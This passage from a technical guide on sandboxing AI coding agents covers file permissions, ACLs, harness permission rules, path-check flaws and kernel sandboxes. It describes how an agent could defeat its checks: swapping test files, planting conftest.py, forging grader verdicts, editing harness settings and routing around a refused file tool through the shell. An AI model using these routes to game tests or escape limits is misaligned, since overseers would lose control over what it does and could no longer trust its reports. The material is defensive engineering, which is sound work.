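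The file modes come from the *umask*, a per-process setting that lists the permissions to leave out of new files and directories. Programs usually request mode 0666 for a new file. With a umask of 027, the kernel keeps the owner's 6, removes write (2) from the group's 6, and removes all permissions for everyone else, which gives 0640. For a new directory, the usual request of 0777 becomes 0750, and the inherited set-group-ID bit makes it 2750. The typical default umask is 022, according to *umask(2)*, and would produce files that everyone can read.

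The script that starts each harness should therefore run `umask 027` first. Child processes inherit this umask but can change it, so it is only a convention. If a program in the coder's session sets it to 000, new files in `src` get mode 0666. Accounts outside `src-readers` still can't reach them, because the last digit of the directory's mode is 0. But the grader and the publisher could change the coder's code, which the matrix does not allow.

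The set-group-ID bit affects only new files. A test file that `dev` moves in from another directory keeps its old group and mode. Two commands correct the whole tree:

```
chgrp -R tests-readers tests
chmod -R u=rwX,g=rX,o= tests
```

The capital `X` grants execute permission only on directories and on files that somebody can already execute. A plain `chmod -R 0640` would remove search permission from the subdirectories and make the tests in them unreachable. The administrator should restart the harness after any change to group membership, because a running process keeps the groups it started with.

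### Common mistakes

Suppose `dev` wants the coder to contribute tests and changes the mode of the `tests` directory to 2770, which lets the group create files there. The existing `test_cart.py` still belongs to `dev` and has mode 0640, so the coder can't edit it. But write permission on the directory lets the coder create an easier test under another name and rename it to `test_cart.py`, replacing the original. According to *rename(2)*, the replacement happens in a single step, so a test run never finds the file missing.

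Mode 3770 adds the sticky bit (2 + 1 = 3) and prevents the replacement, because the coder can then rename or delete only its own files. It can still add files that affect the other tests. For example, the Python test program pytest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py`, and code in that file can change how every test in the directory reports its result. It is safer to leave `tests` at 2750 and have the coder put its tests in `src`, so that `dev` can copy the good ones into `tests`. Restoring the original tests before each run, as ImpossibleBench did in its read-only condition, also undoes a replacement.

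The grader owns each verdict file, so it can restore write permission even after a finished verdict is set to mode 0440. If the record has to survive a faulty grader, the administrator can create a log file and mark it append-only with `chattr +a`, on filesystems that support this. The grader can then add lines, but it can't change old ones or the file's mode. According to *unlink(2)*, it can't delete the file either.

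If `dev` makes `coder` the owner of `/srv/shop`, for example so that a build tool can create a folder there, the coder can replace the whole `tests` folder. Linux can exchange the old folder and its replacement in one step, and the replacement may be a symbolic link. The coder needs write permission on `tests` itself only to move it into a different parent directory, because the kernel must then update its `..` entry. Creating the build tool's folder in advance removes the need to change the owner of `/srv/shop`. The same risk applies to `/srv` and every other directory above `tests`, so their ownership and permissions need checking too.

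Administrators sometimes give an agent unintended access while repairing permissions. Suppose the coder makes a symbolic link, `src/run.sh`, that points to `/srv/shop/tests/test_cart.py`. If root then runs `chown coder src/run.sh`, the command follows the link and makes the coder the owner of the test. `chmod` also follows links named on its command line, but ignores those found during a recursive run. With the option `-h`, both commands act on the link itself. In a directory that an agent can write to, making such repairs under the agent's account is safer still, because that account can't change anyone else's files.

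The most serious mistake can happen without any loose permission. When the grader runs the tests, Python loads the coder's program into a process that has all the rights of the `grader` account, so a line in `cart.py` could write a passing verdict or read the credentials in the grader's home directory. The grader becomes a *confused deputy*, a component that is made to use its rights on behalf of a component with fewer. In effect, a component that writes code has the rights of every account that runs it. The count of influences doesn't reveal this problem because the coder could already influence the publisher through `src`, which is one reason to keep the directory names beside the pairs.

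The coder's program therefore needs a separate account, `runner`, which belongs to `src-readers` and `tests-readers` and can write only to a scratch directory. The grader starts the tests as `runner`, reads the result and writes the verdict itself. An ordinary process can't switch to another account, so the administrator has to permit this switch. A rule for `sudo`, a program that runs commands under other accounts, can let `grader` run one fixed script as `runner`. The `coder` and `runner` accounts must not be able to write to that script.

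The coder's program can no longer write to `verdicts`, but it may still mislead the grader. If the tests and the program share a process, the program can print a false test summary and exit with a success code. To prevent this, the tests can run as `grader` in a separate process, send inputs to the program running as `runner`, and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

The permissions also don't tie a verdict to a specific version of the code. The coder could change `src` after the tests pass and before the publisher copies it. The grader should therefore test a copy that the coder can't change and include that copy's cryptographic hash in the verdict. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any file does. The publisher can then copy the code into `release`, hash that copy and deploy it only if the hash matches the one in the verdict.

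### Secrecy and integrity rules

The developer filled in the matrix by asking what each job requires. Two rules that researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, developed for military computers in the 1970s use levels instead. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's rule protects secrecy, and Kenneth Biba's protects integrity, which here means keeping untrustworthy information out of trusted components and files. In each, every component and file has a level:

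| Rule | A component may read | A component may write |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | At its own secrecy level or below | At its own secrecy level or above |
| Biba (integrity) | At its own integrity level or above | At its own integrity level or below |

Under Bell–LaPadula, a component that has read a secret can't copy it anywhere a less trusted component could read it. Under Biba, a component can't read text less trustworthy than itself or change a more trustworthy file. Information can therefore move only towards higher secrecy under Bell–LaPadula and only towards lower integrity under Biba.

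In the shop, it seems natural to give the reader and `inbox` level 1, the coder and `src` level 2, the grader and `verdicts` level 3, and the publisher and `release` level 4. If these are secrecy levels and `tests` has level 2, every cell of the matrix follows Bell–LaPadula. If they are integrity levels, all four direct influences break Biba's rule, because each involves a component reading from a lower level. Biba's rule forbids information to move from lower levels to higher ones, but the pipeline must move it that way to turn outside text into a website. If both rules applied with these same levels, information could move only within a level, and no customer message could lead to a change.

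The developer could satisfy Biba's rule by lowering every component and every directory except `tests` to integrity level 1. The publisher would then have the same integrity level as an email from a stranger, which is reasonable for a pipeline that releases code without review.

The usual solution is a trusted exception, meaning a person or program that may raise the level of something after checking it. If `dev` reviews each change, `dev` can raise the code from level 1 to level 4. Passing the tests is a weaker reason to raise it, because tests check only what their author thought of. Secrecy needs an exception too, because the publisher knows the deployment key and writes to a public website. This exception should cover the code the publisher publishes and nothing else in `release`.

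The rules are also useful for single cells of the matrix. Suppose `dev` hides the tests from the coder by raising their secrecy level to 3. Bell–LaPadula then forbids the coder to read the tests but allows it to write to them, so it could overwrite tests it can't see. Biba's rule prevents this if the tests also have a high integrity level. For the deployment log, Biba's rule allows the publisher to write it to `inbox`, because the publisher has the higher integrity level, but Bell–LaPadula forbids it, because the log might contain the key. If both secrecy and integrity matter, each access must satisfy both rules or be a deliberate exception.

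### Groups, access-control lists, mounts and drop folders

Groups are sufficient for the shop, but Linux offers other methods for cases that they don't fit:

| Method | Best suited to | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | One set of accounts with the same rights | The file's owner or root |
| Access-control list | Several accounts with different rights to the same files | The file's owner or root |
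| Read-only mount | Files that even their owner must not change | Root |
| Write-only drop folder | Messages from senders who must not see one another's | The folder's owner or root |

Groups are the easiest to check, because `ls -l` shows the owner, the group and the mode on one line. But a file has only one group. If the shop adds an `auditor` that should read `src` and a `formatter` that should also change files there, no single set of group permissions fits both. An *access-control list* (ACL) adds separate permissions for particular accounts and groups. For example, `setfacl -R -m u:auditor:rX src` lets the auditor read everything now in `src`.

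According to *acl(5)*, the kernel uses the owner's entry if the process runs under the owner's account. Otherwise it looks for an entry for the process's account, then for entries for its groups, and finally uses the entry for everyone else. A limit called the *mask* applies to the entries for groups and for accounts other than the owner's. If the auditor's entry grants reading and writing but the mask grants only reading, the auditor can only read.

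On a file with a mask, using `chmod` to change the group permissions changes the mask instead. Running `chmod g+w` to give the group write access could therefore activate the auditor's write permission, which the mask had been blocking. Running `chmod 0600` would shut the auditor out but leave its entry in the access control list. `ls -l` shows a plus sign after the permissions of a file with such a list, and `getfacl` prints the entries.

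ACLs can also replace the umask for new files. The command `setfacl -d -m u::rwx,g::rx,o::- src` sets a *default ACL*, which new files in `src` inherit. The kernel then ignores the process's umask there, so a program that requests the usual 0666 gets 0640 even if its umask is 000. The coder can still change the mode afterwards, or remove the default ACL, because it owns the directory. According to *setfacl(1)*, a file's owner can change its ACL just as it can change its mode.

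Groups should only grant access, not deny it, whether through modes or ACLs. A mode such as 0604, which denies access only to the group, is unreliable because a process can sometimes leave a group with the help of a privileged program. For this reason, the ACL manual calls denying access by group bad practice.

A read-only mount is useful when an agent has to run as `dev` and so owns the tests. Two commands, again run as root, make the folder read-only for every account that reaches it by this path:

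```
mount --bind /srv/shop/tests /srv/shop/tests
mount -o remount,bind,ro /srv/shop/tests
```

A *bind mount* makes a directory tree available at a second path or, as here, places it over itself. Making the mount read-only takes two steps because, according to *mount(2)*, the kernel ignores the read-only flag when it creates a bind mount. In *Read-only bind mounts*, dmjacobsen (2015), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, warned that omitting `bind` from the second command makes the whole underlying filesystem read-only.

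Neither `chmod` nor a change of owner gets around the mount, and removing it requires administrator privileges. The agent also can't swap the folder, because the kernel doesn't allow a mount point to be renamed. But the restriction covers only this path, so if the same files are also available through another mount, they may still be writable there. The mount also prevents `dev` from editing a test without help from root.

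A write-only drop folder lets components leave messages that other components can't read. In the shop, any component might need to tell `dev` that a task is impossible or that a message looks like an attack. The administrator can create a `reports` directory in `/srv/shop` with owner `dev`, group `dev` and mode 3733, as long as nobody else belongs to the group `dev`. The last two 3s (2 + 1) let the other accounts create files and reach them by name but not list the directory. The leading 3 sets the set-group-ID bit and the sticky bit, and the sticky bit keeps senders from deleting or renaming one another's reports.

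With a umask of 027, a report from the coder has mode 0640 and belongs to the user `coder` and the group `dev`. `dev` can read it through the group, and the other components can't, even if they guess its name. Since only `dev` reads the folder, the folder gives components no new way to influence each other. The sender owns its report and can change or delete it later, so `dev` should copy any report that might serve as evidence.

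## Path checks and command filters inside the agent's own program

A harness can restrict an agent without separate accounts. Before it carries out a tool call, it compares the path or command in the call with a list of rules, and then runs the call, asks the user or refuses. The rules take a few lines in a settings file and no administrator rights. For a developer who starts Claude Code in `/srv/shop`, they might look like this:

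```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "deny":  ["Edit(/tests/**)"]
}
```

In Claude Code, `Edit` rules apply to file changes and `Bash` rules apply to shell commands. The agent may change the program and record its changes without asking, needs approval to send them to another machine with `git push`, and may not edit the tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule.

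Path checks and command filters in the harness are much stronger than a sentence in the prompt, because the harness applies them whatever the model produces, and no text in a customer's message can change the result. But the harness applies them to the tool call, not to the file operation. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (August 2026), distinguishes two ways of opening a file. The built-in file tools run inside the harness's own process, so the harness can identify exactly which file they will open. Shell commands start other programs, which open files themselves.

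The rule against editing `tests` stops the edit tool. If the agent instead runs `python3 fix.py`, and `fix.py` writes to a test, the harness can check only the text `python3 fix.py`. Claude Code narrows this gap by also applying path rules to the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files named after `>` or `<`. It can't apply them to a script that opens files itself, or to `grep -r`, which searches files the command doesn't name.

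Rules can also fail because they are written incorrectly. Claude Code accepts the rule `Write(docs/**)` but checks all edits against `Edit` rules, so the `Write` rule never applies to an edit. A path with one leading slash starts from a directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule, so `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings protects `~/.claude/secrets`, not the project's `secrets` folder. Neither mistake blocks anything the agent needs, so normal use doesn't reveal it. Asking the agent to do the forbidden thing once, with a harmless file, can reveal such mistakes.

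The defaults differ widely between products. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses:

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default rules for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse to write | 120 |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 |
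| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 |

Copilot's command rules take up 5,600 lines of code and Codex CLI's take up 4,700. Both are much smaller than the Linux kernel, but verifying them in Anderson's sense would also require knowing what every program a command might start will do.

### Which checks hold in three harnesses

Li and colleagues tested where the checks apply in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The researchers used the same model, `gpt-6.1-sol`, in all three harnesses and fixed the version of each harness. They ran the harnesses without their interactive interfaces, so nobody could answer approval prompts.

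In *scripted* runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model. These runs show whether the harness blocks an action, regardless of whether a model would attempt it. In *real-model* runs, a model generated the tool calls, which shows whether the action happens in practice. The researchers judged every result by the state of the container rather than the tool's output, because one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They counted a block only after confirming that the action had been attempted.

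They repeated each real-model test five times, which is enough to show that something can happen but not to show how often. When all *n* runs give the same result, the lower end of the 95% interval they used is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), or about 57% for five runs.

The harnesses have several permission modes, which the researchers tested separately. Roughly, *default* mode asks before risky actions, *edits* mode accepts changes to project files without asking, and *bypass* mode skips the prompts. Codex CLI also runs in a kernel sandbox in the first two modes. The table combines the scripted results for writing outside the workspace and fetching a page from an internal host with the results for changing the harness's own settings:

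| Action | Mode | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write outside the workspace with the file tool | Default, edits | Stopped by approval prompt | Stopped by sandbox | Refused by the tool |
| The same | Bypass | Written | Written | Refused by the tool |
| Write outside the workspace with the shell | Bypass | Written | Written | Written |
| Fetch an internal page with the fetch tool | Not separated | Refused by the tool | Has no such tool | Refused by the tool |
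| Fetch an internal page with the shell | Not separated | Fetched | Fetched | Fetched |
| Change the harness's own settings file | Edits | Not written | Not written | Written |
| The same | Bypass | Written | Written | Written |

Gemini CLI has the strictest file tool of the three. It refused the write even in bypass mode, and neither parent-directory steps nor symbolic links got around it. But when a real model was in charge, it still wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The researchers had asked for the file, so the model didn't need to be malicious or confused. It treated the refusal like any other failed tool call and tried another tool.

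The network results follow the same pattern. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent fetched the internal page in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the harnesses' prompts and tools, but the researchers didn't separate these factors. The scripted run shows that Claude Code's harness would have let the shell make the request, though a developer who watched only Claude Code's agent with the real model might conclude that the harness had blocked it. Anthropic's documentation likewise warns that its rules restricting the fetch tool to certain websites don't stop the shell from reaching others.

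The settings file may hold the permission rules, so an agent that can add to the allow list or remove from the deny list can change what the harness later permits. Li and colleagues showed that the files were writable, but not that a harness then adopted the changes. In Claude Code, the bypass result follows from the design, because bypass mode also skips the prompts that otherwise protect the `.claude` directory. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments.

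A project's settings file can also come from a stranger. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on files in a newly opened project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the most direct one, the project's settings could define a command that ran at start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code wait to read such files until the user agrees to trust the project. Rules that must constrain the agent should be kept in a file that its account can't write to. Claude Code supports this with *managed settings*, which an organisation's administrator controls and users can't override.

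### Why a command's text doesn't determine its effect

Suppose a filter refuses every command that starts with `cp`, so that an agent can't copy files. The following commands leave the same text in `copy.txt`:

```
cp notes.txt copy.txt
cat notes.txt > copy.txt
```

The filter stops the first command but misses the second. Adding a rule against `cat` would not solve the problem, because almost any programming language can read one file and write another. A filter can also miss a different form of the same command. Anthropic notes that a rule against commands beginning with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

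Deny rules fail because a blocked command can be written another way and still have the same effect. Allow rules have a different problem, which is that what an approved command does can change. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines as its test command, and the coder can edit that file. A developer who approves `npm test` once has therefore also approved every later version of it. A broad allow rule for a program that runs other programs restricts almost nothing. For example, `Bash(devbox run *)` permits any command after `devbox run`, including one that deletes files. Anthropic advises writing one rule for each complete command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

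Even a better filter can't always predict whether a program will write to `test_cart.py`. If it could, it could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. We could take any program that never touches the file and add a line at the end that writes to it. The new program would write to the file exactly when the original reaches its end, so predicting the write would also show whether the original finishes. No program can determine that in every case. A filter therefore has to refuse some harmless commands, let some harmful ones through, or both. The kernel doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it checks permission when a process tries to open the file.

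Claude Code's filter errs towards caution in many places. Each precaution closes one known gap, but the list of gaps can never be complete. The filter splits a chain of commands at operators such as `&&` and `;`, and the chain runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. It ignores wrappers such as `timeout 30` and checks the command inside. A general rule that allows `find` doesn't cover `find` with `-delete`, and a command of more than 10,000 characters always needs approval. Changing to another directory and running `git` there also triggers a prompt, because `git` may run scripts in that directory.

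Developers can add a *hook*, their own program that the harness runs before each tool call and that can block the call. A hook can apply stricter logic than a pattern, but both have to check a shell command before it has any effect.

Filters are still useful. An agent that isn't trying to get around a rule will usually write `git push` in the ordinary way, so an approval prompt for that command catches most accidental pushes. Narrow allow rules also save the user from many unnecessary prompts. And filters can express distinctions that file permissions can't, such as allowing commits but not pushes. But a filter alone is not enough to protect a file.

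### Checking where a path leads

Path checks are more likely to work than command filters, because a file tool does one known thing to one named file. If an agent has no shell and no other tool that runs programs, it can reach files only through its file tools, so their path checks cover every access. In Claude Code, a deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool removes the tool from the model's input. The shop's reader only saves messages in `inbox`, so it might not need a shell.

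The boundary then depends on the path check. In 2025, several well-known products had errors in their path checks, which their developers have since fixed. The examples below assume a file tool that may only use files in `/srv/shop/src`.

The simplest check asks whether the requested path begins with the allowed one:

```
allowed:    /srv/shop/src
requested:  /srv/shop/src-old/cart.py
```

A check that only tests whether a path begins with the text `src` also accepts `src-old`, which is a different directory. The reference filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, had this flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), part of a public catalogue of security flaws, versions before 2025.7.1 could allow access to unintended files if their path began with the text of an allowed directory. A correct check splits both paths at the slashes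 and compares them part by part.

Comparing part by part isn't enough if the path contains a parent-directory step:

```
allowed:    /srv/shop/src
requested:  /srv/shop/src/../tests/test_cart.py
```

The first three parts match, but the `..` leads back up to `/srv/shop`, and the kernel opens a test file. The check has to work out where the path leads before comparing it. Deleting each `..` from the text, together with the name before it, gives the wrong answer if that name is a symbolic link. If `src/lib` links to `/opt/python/lib`, the kernel resolves `src/lib/..` to `/opt/python`, but editing the text gives `src`.

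Symbolic links also cause trouble without any `..`:

```
requested:  /srv/shop/src/docs/test_cart.py
on disk:    /srv/shop/src/docs -> /srv/shop/tests
```

As with the link to the payroll directory, a program has to check the disk to tell that `docs` leads out of the allowed directory. The same MCP server also had this flaw, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), and the same update fixed it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes it as "link following", a type of error much older than AI agents. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that six of the seven with file tools mishandled links that led outside the workspace.

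The remedy for parent steps and links is to *resolve* the path first, which means following every link and every `..` until only the real location is left, and to compare afterwards. Anthropic gives the same order for the folders that users share with its Cowork product, because a link inside an authorised folder can otherwise lead out of it. In Python, three lines handle all the cases so far:

```
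root = Path("/srv/shop/src").resolve()
target = (root / requested).resolve()
allowed = target.is_relative_to(root)
```

The last line compares the paths part by part. The first line is necessary because the allowed directory may itself lie behind a link, and without that line the tool would then refuse every file in it. After the check, the tool should open `target`, not the path the model supplied.

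A symbolic link has its own path and resolves to another, so a rule could be checked against either. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both paths match it, and a deny rule if either does. If a link inside the project points to a private SSH key in `~/.ssh`, an allow rule for the project therefore doesn't apply, and a deny rule for `~/.ssh` does. If Claude Code can't resolve a path, for example because two links point to each other, its file tools refuse the operation. These are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

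### Several names for one file

Resolving a path removes links, but the result may still not be the only name for the file. On most Macs and Windows machines, the filesystem ignores the difference between capital and small letters:

```
protected:  /srv/shop/src/settings.json
requested:  /srv/shop/src/Settings.json
```

On a case-insensitive filesystem, two paths that differ only in capitalization open the same file. A check that compares the letters exactly treats them as two files, so a rule that protects the first doesn't apply to the second. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* describes such an error in the code editor Cursor. Up to version 1.6.23, Cursor's protection for its sensitive configuration files was case-sensitive, so an agent that followed a prompt injection could change them. Some of these files determine what Cursor runs, so an attacker could use this flaw to run code on the machine.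 Version 1.7 fixed it.

Converting both names to lowercase helps, but filesystems also differ in how they treat accented letters. Checking whether both names refer to the same file is more reliable. Python's `os.path.samefile` does this by comparing the files' *inode numbers*, which are unique within a filesystem, and the device numbers that identify their filesystems. This works only for files that exist, so to prevent an agent from creating a protected file, the tool should protect the whole directory that would contain it.

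Letter case mainly endangers deny rules. An allow rule that compares too strictly refuses a file it should have allowed, which is annoying but safe. *Hard links*, by contrast, can defeat both kinds. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, with the same standing as the first:

```
outside:  /srv/shop/prices.csv   (inode 48213)
inside:   /srv/shop/src/p.csv    (inode 48213)
```

If `p.csv` is a hard link to a protected file, resolving its path still returns `p.csv`, which lies inside the allowed directory, because there is no symbolic link to follow. If the tool has a list of protected files, it can compare inode numbers. Without such a list, it can use the filesystem's link count to refuse writes to any file with more than one name. This will sometimes block legitimate work, because some package managers use hard links to save space. Putting the protected files on a separate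 filesystem avoids the problem, because hard links can't cross filesystems.

Whole directories can have second names too. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule for `/etc` didn't apply to a request that used the real location, because the harness resolved the requested path but not the path in the rule:

```
denied:     /etc/hosts
requested:  /private/etc/hosts
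```

Claude Code now applies such rules to both locations. Any tool with deny rules should likewise resolve the rules as well as the requests.

### Checks at the wrong moment or against the wrong directory

A path can change its meaning after the check. Suppose a tool checks `src/out.txt` and then opens it, while another process is working in the same directory:

```
at the check:  src/out.txt is an ordinary file
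at the open:   src/out.txt -> /srv/shop/tests/test_cart.py
```

A tool can check a path correctly and then open a different file, because the file behind the path changed after the check. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. The gap between check and use usually lasts a fraction of a millisecond, but an approval prompt can stretch it to minutes, and the file may change after the user approves its path but before the write. Li and colleagues point out that the same weakness defeated earlier security tools that checked system calls from outside the kernel, and that hooks on tool calls are also open to it.

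The remedy is to check the file that the tool has opened. The tool opens the file without emptying it, gets the open file's location from the kernel, and writes only if that location is allowed. Similarly, when a tool opens an approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the location it checked. Linux can also do the check and the open in one step. Its `openat2` system call accepts a starting directory and an option, `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, that makes the open fail if any part of the path leads outside that directory. The kernel follows the links itself, so nothing can change between the check and the open. Hard links still need separate treatment.

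Finally, a perfect check is useless if it compares the path with the wrong directory. A tool call often includes a working directory in which to run the command:

```
user started the session in:  /srv/shop/src
tool call asks to run in:     /srv/shop
```

A harness should set the boundary for writes before the model produces anything, and treat a working directory in a tool call as one more path to check. Otherwise, the model can bring other directories inside the boundary by naming a different working directory. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* reports that Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 had a bug in the sandbox's configuration that let a working directory from the model's output become the area in which commands could write. The bug did not affect the sandbox's restriction on network access. The sandbox itself worked, but the harness had given it the wrong boundary. Since version 0.39.0,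 Codex CLI has based the boundary on the directory where the user started the session.

File permissions apply whichever path is used to reach a file. If a file tool runs as `coder`, a faulty path check can't give the agent access to anything `coder` couldn't already reach. But if a developer starts an MCP server from their own terminal, it runs as `dev` even when the agent using it runs as `coder`. The server is then a confused deputy, and only its path check protects the tests from the agent. Running the server as `coder` removes that risk.

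## Confining the whole process

Separate accounts limit an agent's access to other accounts' files, but `coder` can still read any file whose mode lets everyone read it, and it can connect to any server on the internet. Creating accounts also takes administrator rights, which many developers don't have on their work machines. A *sandbox*, an operating-system restriction on what a process and its child processes can reach, helps with both problems. It applies in addition to ordinary file permissions, so it can remove a process's rights but not add any.

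### How child processes inherit the limits

A Linux process starts another program by making a copy of itself, which then loads the new program. The kernel copies the sandbox's limits to the new process and keeps them when the program loads. If a harness starts a confined shell, the same limits apply to the test runner that the shell starts and to any script that the tests start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason to set limits in the operating system and not only in the harness.

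A process normally gains rights when it loads a program such as `sudo`, which would let it get around the limits. Linux's `no_new_privs` flag prevents this for a process and all its descendants. A process without administrator rights must set the flag before it can confine itself. In the shop, the grader therefore can't use `sudo` from inside a sandbox to start the tests as `runner`. Instead, the fixed script that `sudo` runs should set up the sandbox after `sudo` has switched to the `runner` account.

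The limits don't apply to a program that starts outside the sandbox, even if it runs a script that the agent wrote inside.

### Landlock and seccomp

With *Landlock*, a process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations it needs in each. The kernel then refuses those kinds of operation everywhere else. It checks the rules when the process opens, creates or removes a file, and applies them to the location the path resolves to, so symbolic links and `..` can't bypass them. The process can tighten its limits later but not loosen them.

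Newer versions of Linux have extended Landlock beyond files. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Landlock can also limit TCP ports and, since Linux 6.12, stop a process from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox. This keeps two agents that share an account from stopping each other. Landlock doesn't cover UDP or ICMP traffic, so a sandbox needs another mechanism for those.

*seccomp* filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel. The filter runs at the start of each call and can refuse it based on its type and numeric arguments. It can't select calls by file, because a call contains only the memory address of the path. seccomp is more useful for blocking access to parts of the kernel that ordinary programs rarely need, so that an agent can't exploit flaws in them. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor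 uses Landlock for files and seccomp for unsafe calls on Linux.

Some rules depend on details such as a server's address, which a filter can't read either. seccomp can pause the system call and pass it to a *supervisor*, a program outside the sandbox. This can create another time-of-check to time-of-use error. If the supervisor approves the address and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the address again from the process's memory, where another thread may have changed it. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's tool, avoids the error by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

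### bubblewrap and mount namespaces

A *mount namespace* determines which directories exist for a process and at which paths. The program *bubblewrap* creates a new, empty one and adds only the directories named on its command line. In the shop, the script that runs the tests as `runner` could contain this command:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
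  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/shop/src /srv/shop/src \
  --ro-bind /srv/shop/tests /srv/shop/tests \
  --setenv PYTHONPATH /srv/shop/src \
  --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session \
  python3 -m pytest /srv/shop/tests
```

Each `--ro-bind` mounts a directory read-only. `--tmpfs /tmp` provides an empty temporary directory that disappears when the tests end, and `--unshare-all` cuts the tests off from the network and the host's other processes. If `cart.py` tries to open `/srv/shop/verdicts`, the kernel returns "No such file or directory", whatever the permissions on the real directory. The tests still share the host's kernel and the mounted directories.

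Bubblewrap needs *user namespaces* to work without administrator rights. Inside one, a process can arrange its own mounts as an administrator could, without gaining rights over the host. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block unprivileged use of these namespaces by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives a profile that an administrator can use to allow it for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, so the profile is safer.

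### Seatbelt on macOS

*Seatbelt* is the sandbox built into macOS. The command `sandbox-exec` starts a program with a profile, a list of rules about files, the network and other operations. The kernel checks each operation by the program or its descendants against the profile as it happens.

Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` in 2016, but according to Haugland, Chrome still relies on Seatbelt. Cursor chose Seatbelt over three alternatives. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

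### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container uses several namespaces to separate its files, processes and network, and usually adds a seccomp filter. The files come from a packaged *image*, which gives every agent the same environment. But the container's system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the host.

*gVisor* puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most of the container's system calls itself, so the container can reach much less of the host's kernel, but system calls take longer and some build tools don't work properly.

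A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. It shares only the *hypervisor*, which provides that hardware, and any folders the user mounts. Those folders can still be the main risk. Docker's sandboxes, for example, run each agent in its own small virtual machine, or *microVM*, but by default the agent can change or delete anything in the mounted project, including hidden files and build scripts.

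### Choosing a mechanism

The rows run roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest:

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Administrator rights | Changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock with seccomp | Kernel, permitted files | About 6 ms (Sandlock) | None | Tighten while running, restart to loosen |
| Seatbelt | Kernel, permitted files | No comparable figure | None | Edit the profile and restart |
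| bubblewrap | Kernel, mounted directories | About 30 ms | None, or once to permit user namespaces | Edit the command and restart |
| Container | Kernel, mounted directories | About 300 ms | Usually for set-up | Recreate the container |
| Container with gVisor | Small part of the kernel, mounted directories | About 200 ms | Usually for set-up | Recreate the container |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, mounted directories | About 100 ms for a microVM, longer for a full one | Usually for set-up | Change its mounts or network rules, often with a restart |

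The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who measured Sandlock and Docker on one computer and give approximate figures for the others. Running the trivial program `/bin/echo` took about 6 ms in Sandlock, which is 5 ms longer than without it. Running it in a new Docker container took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. For an agent that runs 300 short commands, this would add up to about 2 seconds with Sandlock and 80 seconds with a new Docker container for each command. A harness can avoid most of the difference by keeping one container open for the whole session.

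Programs also ran at nearly full speed inside Sandlock. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the measurement noise. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its unconfined speed. Network rules that need the supervisor had a larger effect, raising the round trip for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay is still negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

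Sandlock also behaved correctly in ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions. The checks confirm that the basic rules work, but ten are too few to find subtle flaws.

For a developer's own project, the mechanisms in the first three rows have little enough overhead to leave on all the time. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine. The shop's coder reads messages from strangers, so a virtual machine would suit it too, with `src` mounted writable and `inbox` and `tests` mounted read-only.

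### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic contains Claude differently in three products. On the chat site claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that keeps no files after the session. Claude can't damage the user's computer, but it also can't work on the files there.

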